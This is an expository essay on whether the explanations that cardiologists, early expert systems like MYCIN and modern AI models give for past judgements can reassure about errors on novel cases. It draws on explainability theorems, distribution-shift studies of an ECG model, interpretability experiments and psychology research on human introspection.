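# Whether explanations from experts or AI systems can reassure about errors in novel cases

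## What would it take for an explanation to reassure about a new case?

People who make judgements on behalf of others usually give reasons for them. A doctor explains a diagnosis, an engineer explains why a bridge will hold, and since the 1970s researchers have built computer advisers that print reasons for their advice. An explanation is the reasons a person or system states for a judgement, before or after giving it. Listeners sometimes take good reasons for one judgement as grounds to expect that the next will be right too. Whether that expectation is justified is a question about human experts as much as about AI. It is hardest to answer when the next case is novel, meaning that it differs, in a way that may affect the answer, from the cases the expert or system learned from or was tested on.

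Suppose a man has an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical signal. A cardiologist reads the trace, examines him and concludes that he has no heart disease because his rhythm is regular, his trace is normal and he has no murmur. An AI model reaches the same conclusion from the trace and lists the features that most influenced it, such as the width of the main spike. An ultrasound scan of the heart later confirms that both were right. The next patient takes a drug that affects the heart and was released last month. The cardiologist has never seen a trace from anyone on this drug, and the model's training data contain none. Should the good reasons given for the first patient reassure anyone about the second?

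The patients are invented, but models of this kind exist. One, EchoNext, is designed to detect structural heart disease (faults in the valves, walls or chambers). Physics World reported that it did better than cardiologists in *Deep-learning model outperforms cardiologists in identifying hidden heart disease* (2025). Otabor, Hassan and colleagues (2026) tested the smaller public version, EchoNext-Mini, at a hospital that had supplied none of its data, in *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease*.

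A machine-learning model of this sort is a formula with very many adjustable values, called weights. Its developers feed it past cases with known answers, and a training procedure adjusts the weights to bring the outputs closer to those answers. The developers keep some cases back, using one part (the validation set) to choose between versions of the model and the rest (the test set) to measure the final version. The data released with EchoNext-Mini contain 100,000 ECGs from 36,286 patients at one New York medical centre, and 5,442 of those ECGs form the test set. The usual score is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. It equals the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the disease above a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. EchoNext-Mini scored 0.820. That figure is a track record, a measure of how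 well the model did on past cases, and it covers patients from the same pool as the training patients.

Although anyone may download the model's weights, nobody can read the reason for a judgement from them. The model is therefore opaque, meaning that an observer cannot follow its workings. The cardiologist's brain is opaque as well. This is why there is interest in post-hoc explanations, which the decider or a separate tool gives after the judgement. The cardiologist's answer to "why?" is an example. For AI models, a common form is the feature attribution, which scores how much each input contributed to the output. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) describes two widely used tools for producing feature attributions. LIME queries the model on altered versions of the case and fits a simple, readable model to the results. SHAP treats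 the inputs as players in a cooperative game and divides the output among them as if it were the winnings. Language models can also produce a chain of thought, which is step-by-step text written before the answer. Because it comes first, it looks more like reasoning than like an afterthought, but the order does not by itself establish that the text produced the answer.

### Feeling reassured and having good reason

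A listener can feel reassured for poor reasons, such as the speaker's calm voice. An explanation gives good reason to think an error on the next case less likely only if deciders who are about to get that case wrong are less likely to have given such an explanation than deciders who are about to get it right.

Suppose one in ten judgements about patients on the new drug will be wrong. If the deciders who will get the new case wrong explain the earlier case well just as often as the others do, then hearing a good explanation leaves the chance of error at one in ten, however much calmer the listener feels. If they explain it well only half as often, a good explanation lowers the chance to one in nineteen. A good explanation is therefore a reason to expect fewer errors only if deciders who are about to err give one less often. It takes experiments to find out how closely people's confidence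 follows this arithmetic.

### Three links

The reasons given about the first man bear on the second, who is on the new drug, only if three conditions hold. The explanation must be faithful, meaning that it names what actually produced the judgement. It must be sound, meaning that the stated reasons are true and support the judgement, whether or not they produced it. And the reasons must still apply, meaning that they count as much for the second man as they did for the first. Each condition can fail while the other two hold.

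An explanation must first be faithful, meaning that it describes how the verdict was actually reached. Suppose the cardiologist judged the first man by how well he looked, not by the reasons she gave. Those reasons were true and supported her verdict, and they would work for the next patient too, since he has a murmur that anyone relying on murmurs would catch. But the drug gives him a healthy colour, so she sends him home. The model can go wrong in the same way. EchoNext-Mini takes in seven measurements besides the trace, including heart rate, which the drug slows. Its attribution tool may attribute the output to the width of the spike when the output depended mostly on heart rate. Phillips and colleagues distinguish "explanation accuracy" from "decision accuracy" because an explanation can misdescribe how a system reached a right answer or accurately describe how it reached a wrong one.

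Now suppose the cardiologist says truthfully that she concluded the first man's valves were fine because he has no symptoms. That is a poor reason, since valve disease often goes undiagnosed until someone does a scan, as Otabor and colleagues point out. She was right about him by luck. The drug doesn't change how symptoms relate to valve disease, so her reason is just as weak for the second man.

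EchoNext-Mini supplies a real case of something similar. Besides its overall verdict it gives a probability for each of eleven component conditions, and Otabor and colleagues found all eleven far too high. The average figure for aortic stenosis, a narrowed valve, was 40 per cent at the new hospital, where about 5 per cent of patients had it. On the model's own test set the average was 34 per cent, again against about 5. An explanation that quoted such a figure as the patient's risk would report faithfully what the model had computed, and it would be false. The fault also travelled from one hospital to the other almost unchanged. (A correction based on how common each condition was in the training data removes most of it.)

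The remaining failure is the hardest to notice because the explanation stays the same. The cardiologist relied on the first man's ECG trace, as she said, and his normal trace was good evidence. But suppose the drug removes the mark that a thickened heart wall usually leaves on an ECG. The second man's trace is also normal, and the cardiologist accurately gives that as her reason, but it is no longer evidence about his heart wall. The model fails in the same way, with an equally accurate list of features. To catch the error, a listener needs to know something about the drug that neither explanation includes. An explanation of why a thick wall affects the trace would at least suggest what to ask.

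A judgement with a broken link may still be right. A cardiologist who cannot describe her own methods may have an excellent track record, and that may give her patients good reason to trust her, but her explanation adds nothing to that reason. A judgement can also be wrong when all three links are intact, because the explanation may leave out a factor that did not matter for the first man but matters a great deal for the second. Any account simpler than the process it describes must, provably, misdescribe it somewhere.

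### Kinds of novelty

A case can be "unlike any before" in at least two ways, which Phillips and colleagues illustrate with a program that classifies birds. Someone may give it a photograph of a bird too blurred to identify, or a photograph of an apple. The blurred bird is a hard case of a kind the program was built for, whereas the only right answer for the apple is that there is no bird.

Medicine has both rare cases of a known kind and cases of a new kind. Pulmonic regurgitation, a leak in one of the heart valves, is rare. Only 0.4 per cent of the ECGs in EchoNext-Mini's test set, about twenty recordings, came from patients with a serious form of it. The model's score for it fell from 0.832 on that test set to 0.723 at the new hospital, the largest drop for any condition. Some of that drop may be noise, because twenty recordings is a small sample. Still, the model has some track record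 on rare cases of a known kind, and more data would add to it. Otabor and colleagues, following the original EchoNext work, left out patients with a repaired or replaced valve, so their study has no figure for them. Those patients are cases of a new kind, as is the man on the new drug.

Whether a case is new or only difficult depends on who is deciding. A cardiologist with twenty years in practice has seen many repaired valves, so they are not new to that cardiologist. Patients with pacemakers are difficult cases for one AI model, rECHOmmend, but their effect on its accuracy is known: *Emerging Artificial Intelligence Tools* reports that it was less accurate for them. Otabor and colleagues excluded ECGs in which a pacemaker was driving the heart's main chambers, so how much accuracy EchoNext-Mini would lose on these patients at the second hospital is unknown.

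Trouble can also arise when no single patient is unusual. Distribution shift is a change in the mix or kind of cases between learning or testing and use. The 45,878 patients at the second hospital were older than those in the New York data (median age 68 against 64), and 69 per cent of them were white, against 29 per cent. The equipment and record-keeping also differed. The overall score fell modestly, from 0.820 to 0.790, but the change varied by condition. The score for leaks of the mitral valve stayed at 0.806, while the score for aortic stenosis fell from 0.859 to 0.783. Otabor and colleagues found that incomplete records could not account for the fall in the aortic stenosis score. Human experts also face distribution shift whenever they change jobs. A cardiologist who moves from an outpatient clinic to intensive care will see few conditions that are new to her, but she will see them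 in very different proportions, and she may make mistakes by relying on habits that worked in the clinic.

### What the first designers wanted explanations for

The hope that explanations would reassure is older than today's opaque models. In the 1970s, Stanford researchers built MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on infections and which drugs to give. It used rules from human experts, of the form "if these findings hold, there is evidence of this strength for that organism". When MYCIN asked a question, the doctor could type WHY to see the rule that had prompted it. Typing HOW showed how the program had reached, or would try to reach, a conclusion. Clancey (2019), who worked on MYCIN, recalled that designers of such systems then considered explanation an obvious requirement.

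*Explanation* (1980), a draft chapter for a book by Randall Davis and Douglas Lenat, concerns TEIRESIAS, the program Davis wrote to produce MYCIN's explanations. According to the chapter, explanations should educate students, reassure more experienced users that the system's conclusions rest on acceptable reasoning, and help experts discover gaps or errors in the program's knowledge. Hasling, Clancey and Rennels gave much the same list in *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System* (1983).

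These aims are separate, and an explanation that meets one can miss another. In one of the chapter's examples, a user asks MYCIN why it matters whether an infection began in hospital. MYCIN replies with a rule that, for a bacterium of a certain shape and staining, infection in hospital is weak evidence of *Pseudomonas*. An experienced doctor sees that the rule is sensible and is satisfied, but a student wants to know why it is true. The rule depends on the fact that some bacteria are especially common in hospitals, which MYCIN had no record of. In a hospital where *Pseudomonas* was scarce, the rule would weaken, but the printed explanation would stay the same.

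Finding errors makes different demands on an explanation. To demonstrate it, MYCIN's developers deleted one of the program's rules and ran a case. The program listed *Pseudomonas* among the likely organisms, and the expert objected. He typed HOW a few times, found that the program had failed to work out the organism's general category, and began entering a new rule. This illustrates how useful a faithful explanation can be, but the expert knew the answer was wrong before he asked for one. The explanation helped him locate the fault. When a patient is on an unfamiliar drug, there may be nobody present who can tell that the answer is wrong.

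Finding errors and reassuring users can conflict. MYCIN's designers ranked accuracy above ease of understanding, and they admitted they were tempted to "dress things up just a bit" where the program's workings were unimpressive. Doing so would have reassured users but made faults harder to find.

In the 1980 chapter, the reassurance concerns conclusions the system has already reached. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a later retrospective by MYCIN's builders, extends it to new cases, saying that users who understand how a system handled several test cases, and find the process reasonable, will be more likely to trust it on new ones. This is plausible, and the 200 physicians the builders surveyed did rank good explanations first among the requirements for such a program. But the retrospective makes the point about acceptance and persuasion, and does not argue that the extra trust would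 be deserved. MYCIN was a favourable case, because its explanations mostly replayed the rules it had used. Even so, at the time of the 1980 draft, much of MYCIN's drug selection ran in program code that TEIRESIAS could not explain, so a doctor who had found the diagnostic rules sensible on ten patients had learned nothing about that code.

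## Why can an explanation of past decisions not rule out a new error?

A fuller explanation program could have covered MYCIN's drug-selection code as well as its rules. But no listener can take in everything that goes into a judgement, so an explanation is nearly always simpler than the process it describes. The details it omits can contain errors that past cases do not reveal.

An explanation can be turned into a rule that someone could apply to other patients. The cardiologist's reasons for clearing the first man become a rule that clears everyone with a regular rhythm, a normal trace and no murmur. Her actual judgement probably drew on more, including things she would struggle to list. If so, there is some possible patient on whom she and the rule would disagree. When such patients are rare among her past cases, a reviewer who compares the rule with her past verdicts will probably find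 perfect agreement. If such patients later become common, the rule and her verdicts will often disagree, and the reviewer could not have predicted this from the earlier comparison. The same problem applies to a list of the features that influenced an AI model, and to the reasons that a language model writes in its own words.

### Simpler means different somewhere

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) wrote, "Explanations must be wrong." Rudin argued that if an explanation matched a model on every input, it would be the same as the model, and nobody would need the original.

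Rao (2025) proved this as a theorem in *The Limits of AI Explainability*. Rao measures a model's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that reproduces all its outputs. An explanation with a shorter program than that must differ from the model on at least one input. If it matched the model on every input, its program would reproduce all the model's outputs and be shorter than the shortest program that does so, which is a contradiction.

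The theorem does not apply to every explanation. A network with millions of weights might happen to compute something that a few lines of code could state, and a short explanation of it could then be exact. The theorem also does not apply to mathematical proofs or to models simple enough to read in full, because they leave nothing out. Where it does apply, it shows only that the explanation and the model differ on at least one input, not how many such inputs there are. Rao distinguishes an explanation's average error from its worst error, and the average can be tiny while the worst is very large. Rao also proves that an explanation meant only for one region of cases can be much simpler than an explanation of the whole model and still be accurate in that region. Explanations of single judgements are mostly local in this way, so they may work well for the next ordinary patient but badly for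 a patient from outside the region.

A check on familiar cases can easily miss a disagreement between the rule and the cardiologist. If they disagree on one past patient in a thousand, a reviewer who compares them on 200 past patients has an 82 per cent chance of finding no disagreement. If they disagree about people on a drug released last month, the reviewer could check any number of earlier patients without finding it.

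Averages can also hide cases already in the data where an explanation disagrees with the model. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) reports that fidelity, meaning how closely an explanation reproduces a model's outputs, was up to 21 per cent lower for disadvantaged groups than for the data as a whole. Anyone can find a gap like that by breaking the results down by group, but not for a group with no members in the data.

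### How much a shift can expose

Pan Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, a preprint from July, puts a number on what happens when the mix of cases changes. Li compares two ways of answering a case. One follows the true pattern in the data, and the other follows the explanation. Each answer incurs a loss, which is a penalty for being wrong. In the simplest version the loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so that the average loss is an error rate. The theorem needs four more ingredients:

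- P is the familiar mix of cases, and ε₀ (epsilon-nought) is the most by which the two average losses differ on it.
- The excess loss on a case is the explanation's loss minus the true pattern's loss.
- A is a region of cases where the explanation is systematically wrong, with an average excess loss of at least δ (delta).
- λ (lambda) is the size of the shift. The new mix draws a share λ of its cases from A alone and the rest from P.

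The result is then

excess loss after the shift ≥ λδ − ε₀.

The proof only requires averaging the excess loss over all cases. Cases drawn from A contribute at least λδ, and the remaining cases contribute 1 − λ times the explanation's average excess loss on familiar cases. That average could be negative, but not lower than −ε₀.

Suppose the explanation's error rate on the familiar mix was within one percentage point of the true pattern's (ε₀ = 0.01), and a quarter of the new cases come from the bad region (λ = 0.25). With δ = 0.8, the bound is 0.25 × 0.8 − 0.01 = 0.19, so the explanation's error rate is now at least 19 points higher than the true pattern's. If the explanation never did better than the true pattern elsewhere, at most one familiar case in eighty came from that region. A λ of about 0.14 is enough to guarantee an excess loss of 0.10.

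Under the theorem's proof, the true pattern's loss may change by up to λ times the largest possible loss, which is 0.25 in this example. Li therefore overstates the theorem in saying that the shift leaves the true pattern's performance unchanged. The new cases may be harder for both, but the gap of 0.19 still holds because it compares the two on the same cases.

Li calls an explanation faithful when it comes close to the true pattern in the data, which is different from identifying what actually produced a judgement. But the algebra is the same whatever the explanation is compared with. We can replace the true pattern with an AI system's outputs or the cardiologist's verdicts, and count a loss of 1 whenever the rule drawn from the explanation gives a different answer. A rule that disagreed with the system on at most 1 per cent of familiar cases will then disagree with it on at least 19 per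 cent of the new ones (in fact at least 20 per cent, because disagreement cannot be negative). The bad region doesn't need to have appeared in the familiar data. The same averaging works if the λ share consists entirely of patients on the new drug, provided the explanation does badly on them.

Li's theorem doesn't estimate how likely the new cases are to fall in the bad region. Li chooses the shift so that they do, and so calls the new mix "adversarial". Patients on the new drug might all fall where the explanation works. The theorem also assumes a region with a large δ, whereas Rao's result guarantees only one input where the explanation and the system differ. Li therefore refutes a guarantee but does not predict a failure. Even where the explanation and the system differ, the system may be right.

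As a remedy, Li proposes combining many explanations that support about equally good predictions. In Li's tests, this improved accuracy, and the gains persisted under distribution shift. Combining may well help, but the same theorem applies to any combined explanation that has its own bad region.

### Equally accurate models with different reasons

Another problem with checking explanations against past cases is that those cases often don't settle which model is right. Training might have produced any of several models with the same test score, and those models may treat new cases differently. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call this underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020).

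Li illustrates this with 10,000 simulated credit scores. Each score starts at 850, gains 2.5 points for each unit of credit history, and loses 15 for each recent inquiry, 4 for each delinquency (a missed payment) and up to 100 for utilisation (the share of available credit in use). Li trained five kinds of model on these data, all of which had low error, and applied SHAP to each. The figures below show roughly how many points each feature moves a score up or down on average.

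| Feature | True formula | Random forest | Support vector machine | Multi-layer perceptron | Convolutional network | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 31.25 | 29.6 | 27.7 | 30.5 | 35.4 | 31.4 |
| Inquiries | 37.5 | 35.8 | 35.6 | 36.5 | 37.8 | 41.8 |
| Delinquencies | 24 | 22.4 | 22.9 | 23.4 | 25.4 | 22.1 |
| Utilisation | 25 | 24 | 22.7 | 23.8 | 22.6 | 23.7 |

A customer who asked whether missed payments or utilisation mattered more would get opposite answers from the convolutional network and the random forest. The disagreement is mild, since inquiries come first and history second in every model, and no figure is more than about 4.3 points from the truth. Li argues that the divergence can only grow in more complicated problems, which is plausible, but a table about one linear formula can't establish it.

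Other work gives better evidence that the problem is real. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares accurate models only on cases where they make the same prediction, and finds that their SHAP attributions still differ, notably between tree-based and linear models. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) says it is already established that equally accurate models of gene activity pick out different genes. A biologist who took one model's list as the reason for a diagnosis could have got a different list from an equally accurate model.

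Some of this spread may come from the attribution tool. SHAP usually estimates its values from random samples, and *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) reports that repeated runs on one unchanged model gave substantially different explanations of the same case. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) therefore warns against treating different attributions as conclusive evidence that two models work differently inside. Models that do work differently might also receive similar explanations.

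Li drew the four credit features independently of one another, which makes the formula easy to learn. In real data, features tend to be correlated, so an explanation can reproduce a model's outputs while using the wrong features. Rudin notes that age and criminal history correlate with race in the criminal justice data she had seen, so an explanation based on race might match the outputs of a model that never uses it. She believes that the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake about COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. *How do I fool you?* (2019) shows that even an explanation with perfect fidelity may rely on entirely different features from those the model uses.

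When two features occur together in familiar cases, relying on one rather than the other makes no difference to the predictions until a case separates them. Two cardiologists might have equal records even though one relies on the ECG and the other on how breathless a patient seems. As long as sick patients have both signs, the doctors reach the same verdicts, and either explanation fits either doctor. They would disagree about sick patients taking a drug that relieves breathlessness without treating the disease.

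*Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) describes a method for deliberately training several models that perform alike on familiar data but behave differently outside it. It concludes that, without further assumptions, testing on familiar data is not a reliable way to pick the model that will do best elsewhere. Success on one unfamiliar dataset doesn't guarantee success on others either, since it may have been accidental.

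### Where attributions are provably right

In a talk at the NeurIPS conference in December 2023, Ulrike von Luxburg, a machine-learning theorist at the University of Tübingen, argued against hoping for an attribution method with a mathematical guarantee. Jessica Hullman reported the talk on the blog *Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science*.

As Hullman reports it, the argument concerns generalised additive models. In the simplest kind, the output is a sum of separate curves, one for each input. A patient's risk, for example, might be one curve for age plus another for heart rate. SHAP provably explains such a model correctly, but anyone who wants to understand the model can just look at the curves.

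In the models that people need help with, inputs interact. A slow heart rate may mean one thing in a patient on the new drug and another in everybody else. An extension called n-Shapley values adds terms for combinations of up to n inputs, and it gives an exact account of the model once n reaches the size of the largest combination the model uses. A deep network may use very large combinations, and thirty inputs can be combined in more than a billion ways. A list of all these combinations would explain nothing to a human reader, while ordinary SHAP averages over them. Hullman compares this with the old search for guarantees about clustering, the automatic sorting of data into groups. Theorists found guarantees only under assumptions so strong that the groups would be obvious from looking at the data.

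Von Luxburg was talking there about people who want the best explanation they can get. She was more pessimistic about a company that has reason to hide why it refused a loan. Because the tools disagree so much, the company can choose a harmless explanation that is still faithful by some definition.

Von Luxburg and her colleagues later published a formal version, *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2025). The paper starts with the set of all functions that the model might be, given what the listener already knows. Learning the model's output on one case rules out some of them, and the explanation rules out more. It counts the explanation as informative only if the remaining functions form a less complex set, measured by how well they can fit random labels.

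Many attribution methods build on the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes as each input changes slightly. If the listener knows that the model is linear, one output and one gradient determine the whole model, so the explanation is as informative as it could be. But if the model might be any differentiable function, the gradient is uninformative, because changing the function only in a tiny neighbourhood of the first patient can give it any gradient there without changing its answers for any other patient in a sample. Günther and colleagues prove similar results for counterfactual explanations, which identify a change to the inputs that would flip the answer, and for SHAP on decision trees of unrestricted depth.

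How informative an explanation is depends on what the listener already knows about the model. SHAP is informative if the listener knows that the trees are shallow, and gradients are informative if the listener knows that the model's slope and curvature stay small. An explanation can also be informative if someone vouches for it across a neighbourhood of similar cases, not just at one point. Günther and colleagues conclude that current explanations of single outputs from deep networks carry no tangible information without such assurances. Real trained networks may be much smoother than an arbitrary function, as a defender of attributions could reply, but someone has to show this for the network in question. An explanation that holds for patients similar to the first man may still fail for the second if the drug has changed his trace enough.

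### Simplified models on unfamiliar cases

The theorems don't show whether simplified accounts of trained networks actually fail on new cases. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024; first posted December 2023) tested this by building simplified versions of trained networks and running them alongside the originals.

Friedman and colleagues trained very small Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on 200,000 strings of brackets. The strings used twenty types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The networks were tested on predicting a closing bracket at least ten positions after its opening partner, which requires finding the most recent bracket that is still open. A Transformer does this using attention, which gives each earlier position a weight. The researchers simplified the attention step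 using methods common in interpretability research, such as reducing the vectors that determine the weights to a few dimensions.

With only four dimensions left, the simplified network matched nearly 100 per cent of the original's predictions on bracket structures from the training data, so it seemed to explain how the original worked. On new structures, the original still performed almost perfectly, but the simplified version deviated considerably. It had kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket sat at an odd or even depth, which was enough for the familiar strings, but had lost finer distinctions that the original used on the unfamiliar ones.

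Another simplification erred in the opposite direction, by overstating how well the original network would do. The researchers made the network put all its attention on the highest-scoring position. This version matched the original on new structures and long strings, but not on strings nested more deeply than any in training. The original got about 75 per cent of those right, and the simplified version did slightly better.

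Friedman and colleagues repeated the exercise with somewhat larger networks that predicted the next character in computer code. They trained the networks on Java and tested them on Java, JavaScript, PHP and Go. Agreement between the original and simplified networks was lower in the unfamiliar languages. The worst case involved words that had appeared earlier in the same function. Simplifying one component, which seems to copy such words, left 75 per cent agreement on Java and as little as 61 per cent on the other languages. But unfamiliar code did not always reduce agreement. There was no visible gap on Java code with deeper nesting than in training, perhaps because human-written code contains other clues to which bracket comes next.

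These networks were tiny by today's standards, and the researchers simplified one component at a time. The experiment is useful mainly because it shows the steps of the general argument in real trained networks. It also shows that an explanation can fail where the system works, since the original network was right about new bracket structures that the explanation got wrong.

### Explainers that adapt to the shift

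Friedman and colleagues suggested that part of the gap might disappear if researchers also fitted the simplification to unfamiliar data. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) do something close to this for larger language models in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*. They study a family of tools, including the sparse autoencoder, in which a second network rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few patterns from a long learned list, or dictionary. Researchers then try to work out what each pattern stands for.

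The tool learns its dictionary from familiar text. On unfamiliar text the model's activity moves in partly different directions, so the dictionary fits it less well. The Geometry-Adaptive Explainer rotates the dictionary towards the new directions, then refits its entries to the new activity. It needs about 2,048 samples of that activity, without correct answers, and takes less than three seconds on the two main test models.

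To test an explainer, Lim and colleagues deleted the 32 features it ranked as most important and measured how far the model's support for its own output fell. A bigger fall means the explainer had found features that mattered. On prompts designed to induce false statements, adaptation raised this score from 0.737 to 0.963 for GPT-2 Small and from 1.021 to 1.693 for Pythia-1.4B. Adaptation mostly matched or beat retraining the explainer on 100 million words or word-pieces. On the much larger Llama-3.1-8B, the score rose only from 0.789 to 0.794.

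Rotating the dictionary without refitting it closed the geometric gap entirely, but the score for GPT-2 Small fell from 0.74 to 0.44. A dictionary can therefore have the right directions and still misidentify what matters. The method also discards some of the original dictionary's directions and does not change the part of the tool that decides which features are active. If the unfamiliar text requires a feature that the tool never learned to detect, adaptation will not add it.

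It also doesn't settle which dictionary to begin with. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that sparse autoencoders trained from different random starting points can learn different features, so the explainer is underspecified too. They want researchers to judge accounts of AI models by whether those accounts correctly predict cases nobody has looked at yet.

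The adaptive method cannot meet that demand before a shift, because it needs samples from the new distribution. Somebody must first notice that the cases have changed and collect enough of them. The method also corrects only the description of what the model is doing. If the model starts making errors on the new cases, a well-adapted explainer will describe the faulty process more accurately, but people need separate evidence about the right answers to know that the process is faulty.

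## How well do human experts explain their own decisions?

Psychologists test how faithfully people explain their judgements by changing one feature of a situation for some people and not for others, seeing whether judgements shift, and asking people what influenced them. If the feature shifted the judgements and people deny that it mattered, their explanations were not faithful. This test is cruder than running a simplified account of a neural network alongside the original and counting where the two disagree, which researchers can't do with a human expert's brain.

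Phillips and colleagues wrote four principles of explainable AI for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and also assessed how well people meet them. The principles require a system to give reasons, make them understandable to their audience, correctly describe how it reached its output, and operate only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is sufficiently confident in its output. People readily give reasons, but the assessment found that these reasons do not reliably describe how they made their decisions. It drew heavily on experiments with ordinary choices.

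### Reasons people give for their choices

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed many such experiments and added several of their own. In one, 52 passers-by compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and picked the best. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, yet nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewer asked directly whether position might have mattered, virtually everyone denied it. Since the pairs were identical, any reason that cited better quality was false as well as unfaithful. Position also affected the choice in a similar test with 378 people, but the four nightgowns in that test were different, so someone could have given a sound reason, such as better fabric, that had little to do with why they chose one.

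An older experiment by Norman Maier shows the same thing in problem-solving. Participants had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart for anyone to hold both. After they were stuck for several minutes, Maier casually set one cord swinging. Most then thought of tying a weight to a cord and using it as a pendulum, typically within 45 seconds. Even under persistent questioning, fewer than a third mentioned the hint. Some participants had first seen a weight twirling on a cord, a hint Maier had shown to be useless. All of them credited the useless hint and denied that the swinging cord had helped. One participant, a psychology professor, said he got the idea by picturing monkeys swinging from trees.

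Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their decisions by judging which causes would be plausible, using theories they share with everyone around them, rather than by observing their own reasoning. Nisbett and Bellows tested this by having women read a long file on an applicant for a counselling job and rate her on four qualities. The researchers varied five details between files, such as whether the applicant was attractive or had spilled coffee at her interview. The readers then reported how each detail had affected each rating. Other people, who had never seen a file, guessed how such details would affect such ratings. In the table, 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

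| Quality rated | Readers' reports compared with real effects | Readers' reports compared with outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers explained their intelligence ratings very accurately, but the outsiders did just as well (0.98). Nisbett and Wilson argued that everyone in a culture learns what ought to count as a sign of intelligence. People agree less about what makes someone likeable, and the readers' explanations of their likeability ratings were useless.

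The evidence has weaknesses. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions of what would matter were no more accurate than the participants' reports. They also accepted that people may have been right to think some other factor mattered more, and that some may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Critics later objected to the statistical tests in several of the studies. A reanalysis of the job-applicant data found clear evidence that the readers had some access to their own reasoning.

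Another method can show that the reasons an individual gives cannot be the real ones. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On three of the fifteen pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap at the time on only 46 of 354 such trials (13 per cent), or at most 26 per cent counting suspicions they voiced only afterwards. A later version with jam and tea gave a similar result.

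Most participants defended a choice they had not made. Some cited features that only the wrong face had. For example, a man who had picked a blonde might say he liked the woman's dark hair. Others described the face they had originally picked, which shows that people sometimes still gave a true reason. Three raters, who did not know which trials involved a switch, scored the explanations for emotion, detail and certainty. They found no difference between explanations of real and switched choices. A listener could not have told the two apart by how detailed or confident they sounded.

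### What experts say they weigh

Choosing stockings or faces takes no training, and little depends on the choice. An expert might explain her decisions better, because she has studied how she is supposed to make them.

Researchers test how well an expert explains her decisions by giving her many cases described by the same few factors and fitting a formula to her verdicts. The formula gives each factor a weight, which reflects how much her verdicts depend on it. The researchers then compare these weights with the ones she thinks she used. If a cardiologist says she gives breathlessness twice as much weight as the ECG, but her verdicts on 200 patients vary far more with the ECG, her stated weights describe her practice poorly.

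Much of the early work of this kind studied stockbrokers and clinical psychologists who diagnosed patients from personality-test scores. Nisbett and Wilson discuss a 1971 review of this work by Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein. Every study that allowed a comparison found serious discrepancies between the weights experts stated and the weights inferred from their judgments. But almost every study also found some agreement, which was nearly the only evidence Nisbett and Wilson could find of people accurately reporting what had influenced them.

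Nisbett and Wilson attributed the agreement to formal training rather than self-observation. Clinicians and brokers are taught which factors should count, so they could have stated roughly the right weights before seeing any cases. To test this, the researchers who studied these experts should also have asked each one what weights an average colleague uses. If a cardiologist's answer predicts her judgments as well as her account of her own weights does, her explanation is evidence of her training rather than of special insight into her own reasoning.

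Weights may also be the wrong way to describe how experts decide. For *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, Slovic (1968) had two stockbrokers rate the growth potential of stocks from eleven factors. Both used the factors "configurally" to a substantial extent, meaning that the importance of one factor depended on the values of others. Even an honest and self-aware broker could not express that in a list with one weight per factor.

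Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, describes these studies as comparing two attempts to recover how an expert decides, one by statistics and one by asking her. A mismatch could therefore arise because the statistical formula is wrong, or because the expert knows how she decides but can't put it into numbers. Reilly and Doherty (1992), in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, made the question easier by showing participants a set of policies inferred from several people's judgements. Participants showed considerable ability to pick out their own, which suggests that people know more about how they decide than they can state. However, the participants were students, and recognition is of limited help to a patient, who has only the doctor's words to go on.

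### Reports made while thinking

The timing of the question may matter too. Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* that the inaccurate reports in earlier studies came from asking people about things they had never attended to. In their model, a person can reliably report what is in her short-term memory, which holds whatever she is attending to at that moment. If she thinks aloud, she reports it directly. If someone asks her later, she has to retrieve it, and she will have forgotten some of it. If someone asks about a thing she never attended to, such as the position of stockings on a table, she has nothing to retrieve, so she infers an answer.

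The model also implies that asking people to describe what they did is better than asking them to agree with a general description. A person who agrees that she solved a puzzle by breaking it into smaller goals may only be guessing. If she immediately describes particular goals, and these fit the other evidence of how she solved it, she most likely remembers them. Nisbett and Wilson had allowed for this possibility. Their studies concerned questions asked seconds or minutes after a judgement, and they accepted that people often know the intermediate results of their thinking.

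A cardiologist who talks while reading an ECG may therefore give a more faithful account than one who explains her conclusion at the end. She might remark that the rate is about 70 and the main spike is narrow, then go back to an odd segment and decide that a loose electrode caused it. That record would show a reviewer what she noticed and in what order, but it would leave out anything that influenced her without her noticing.

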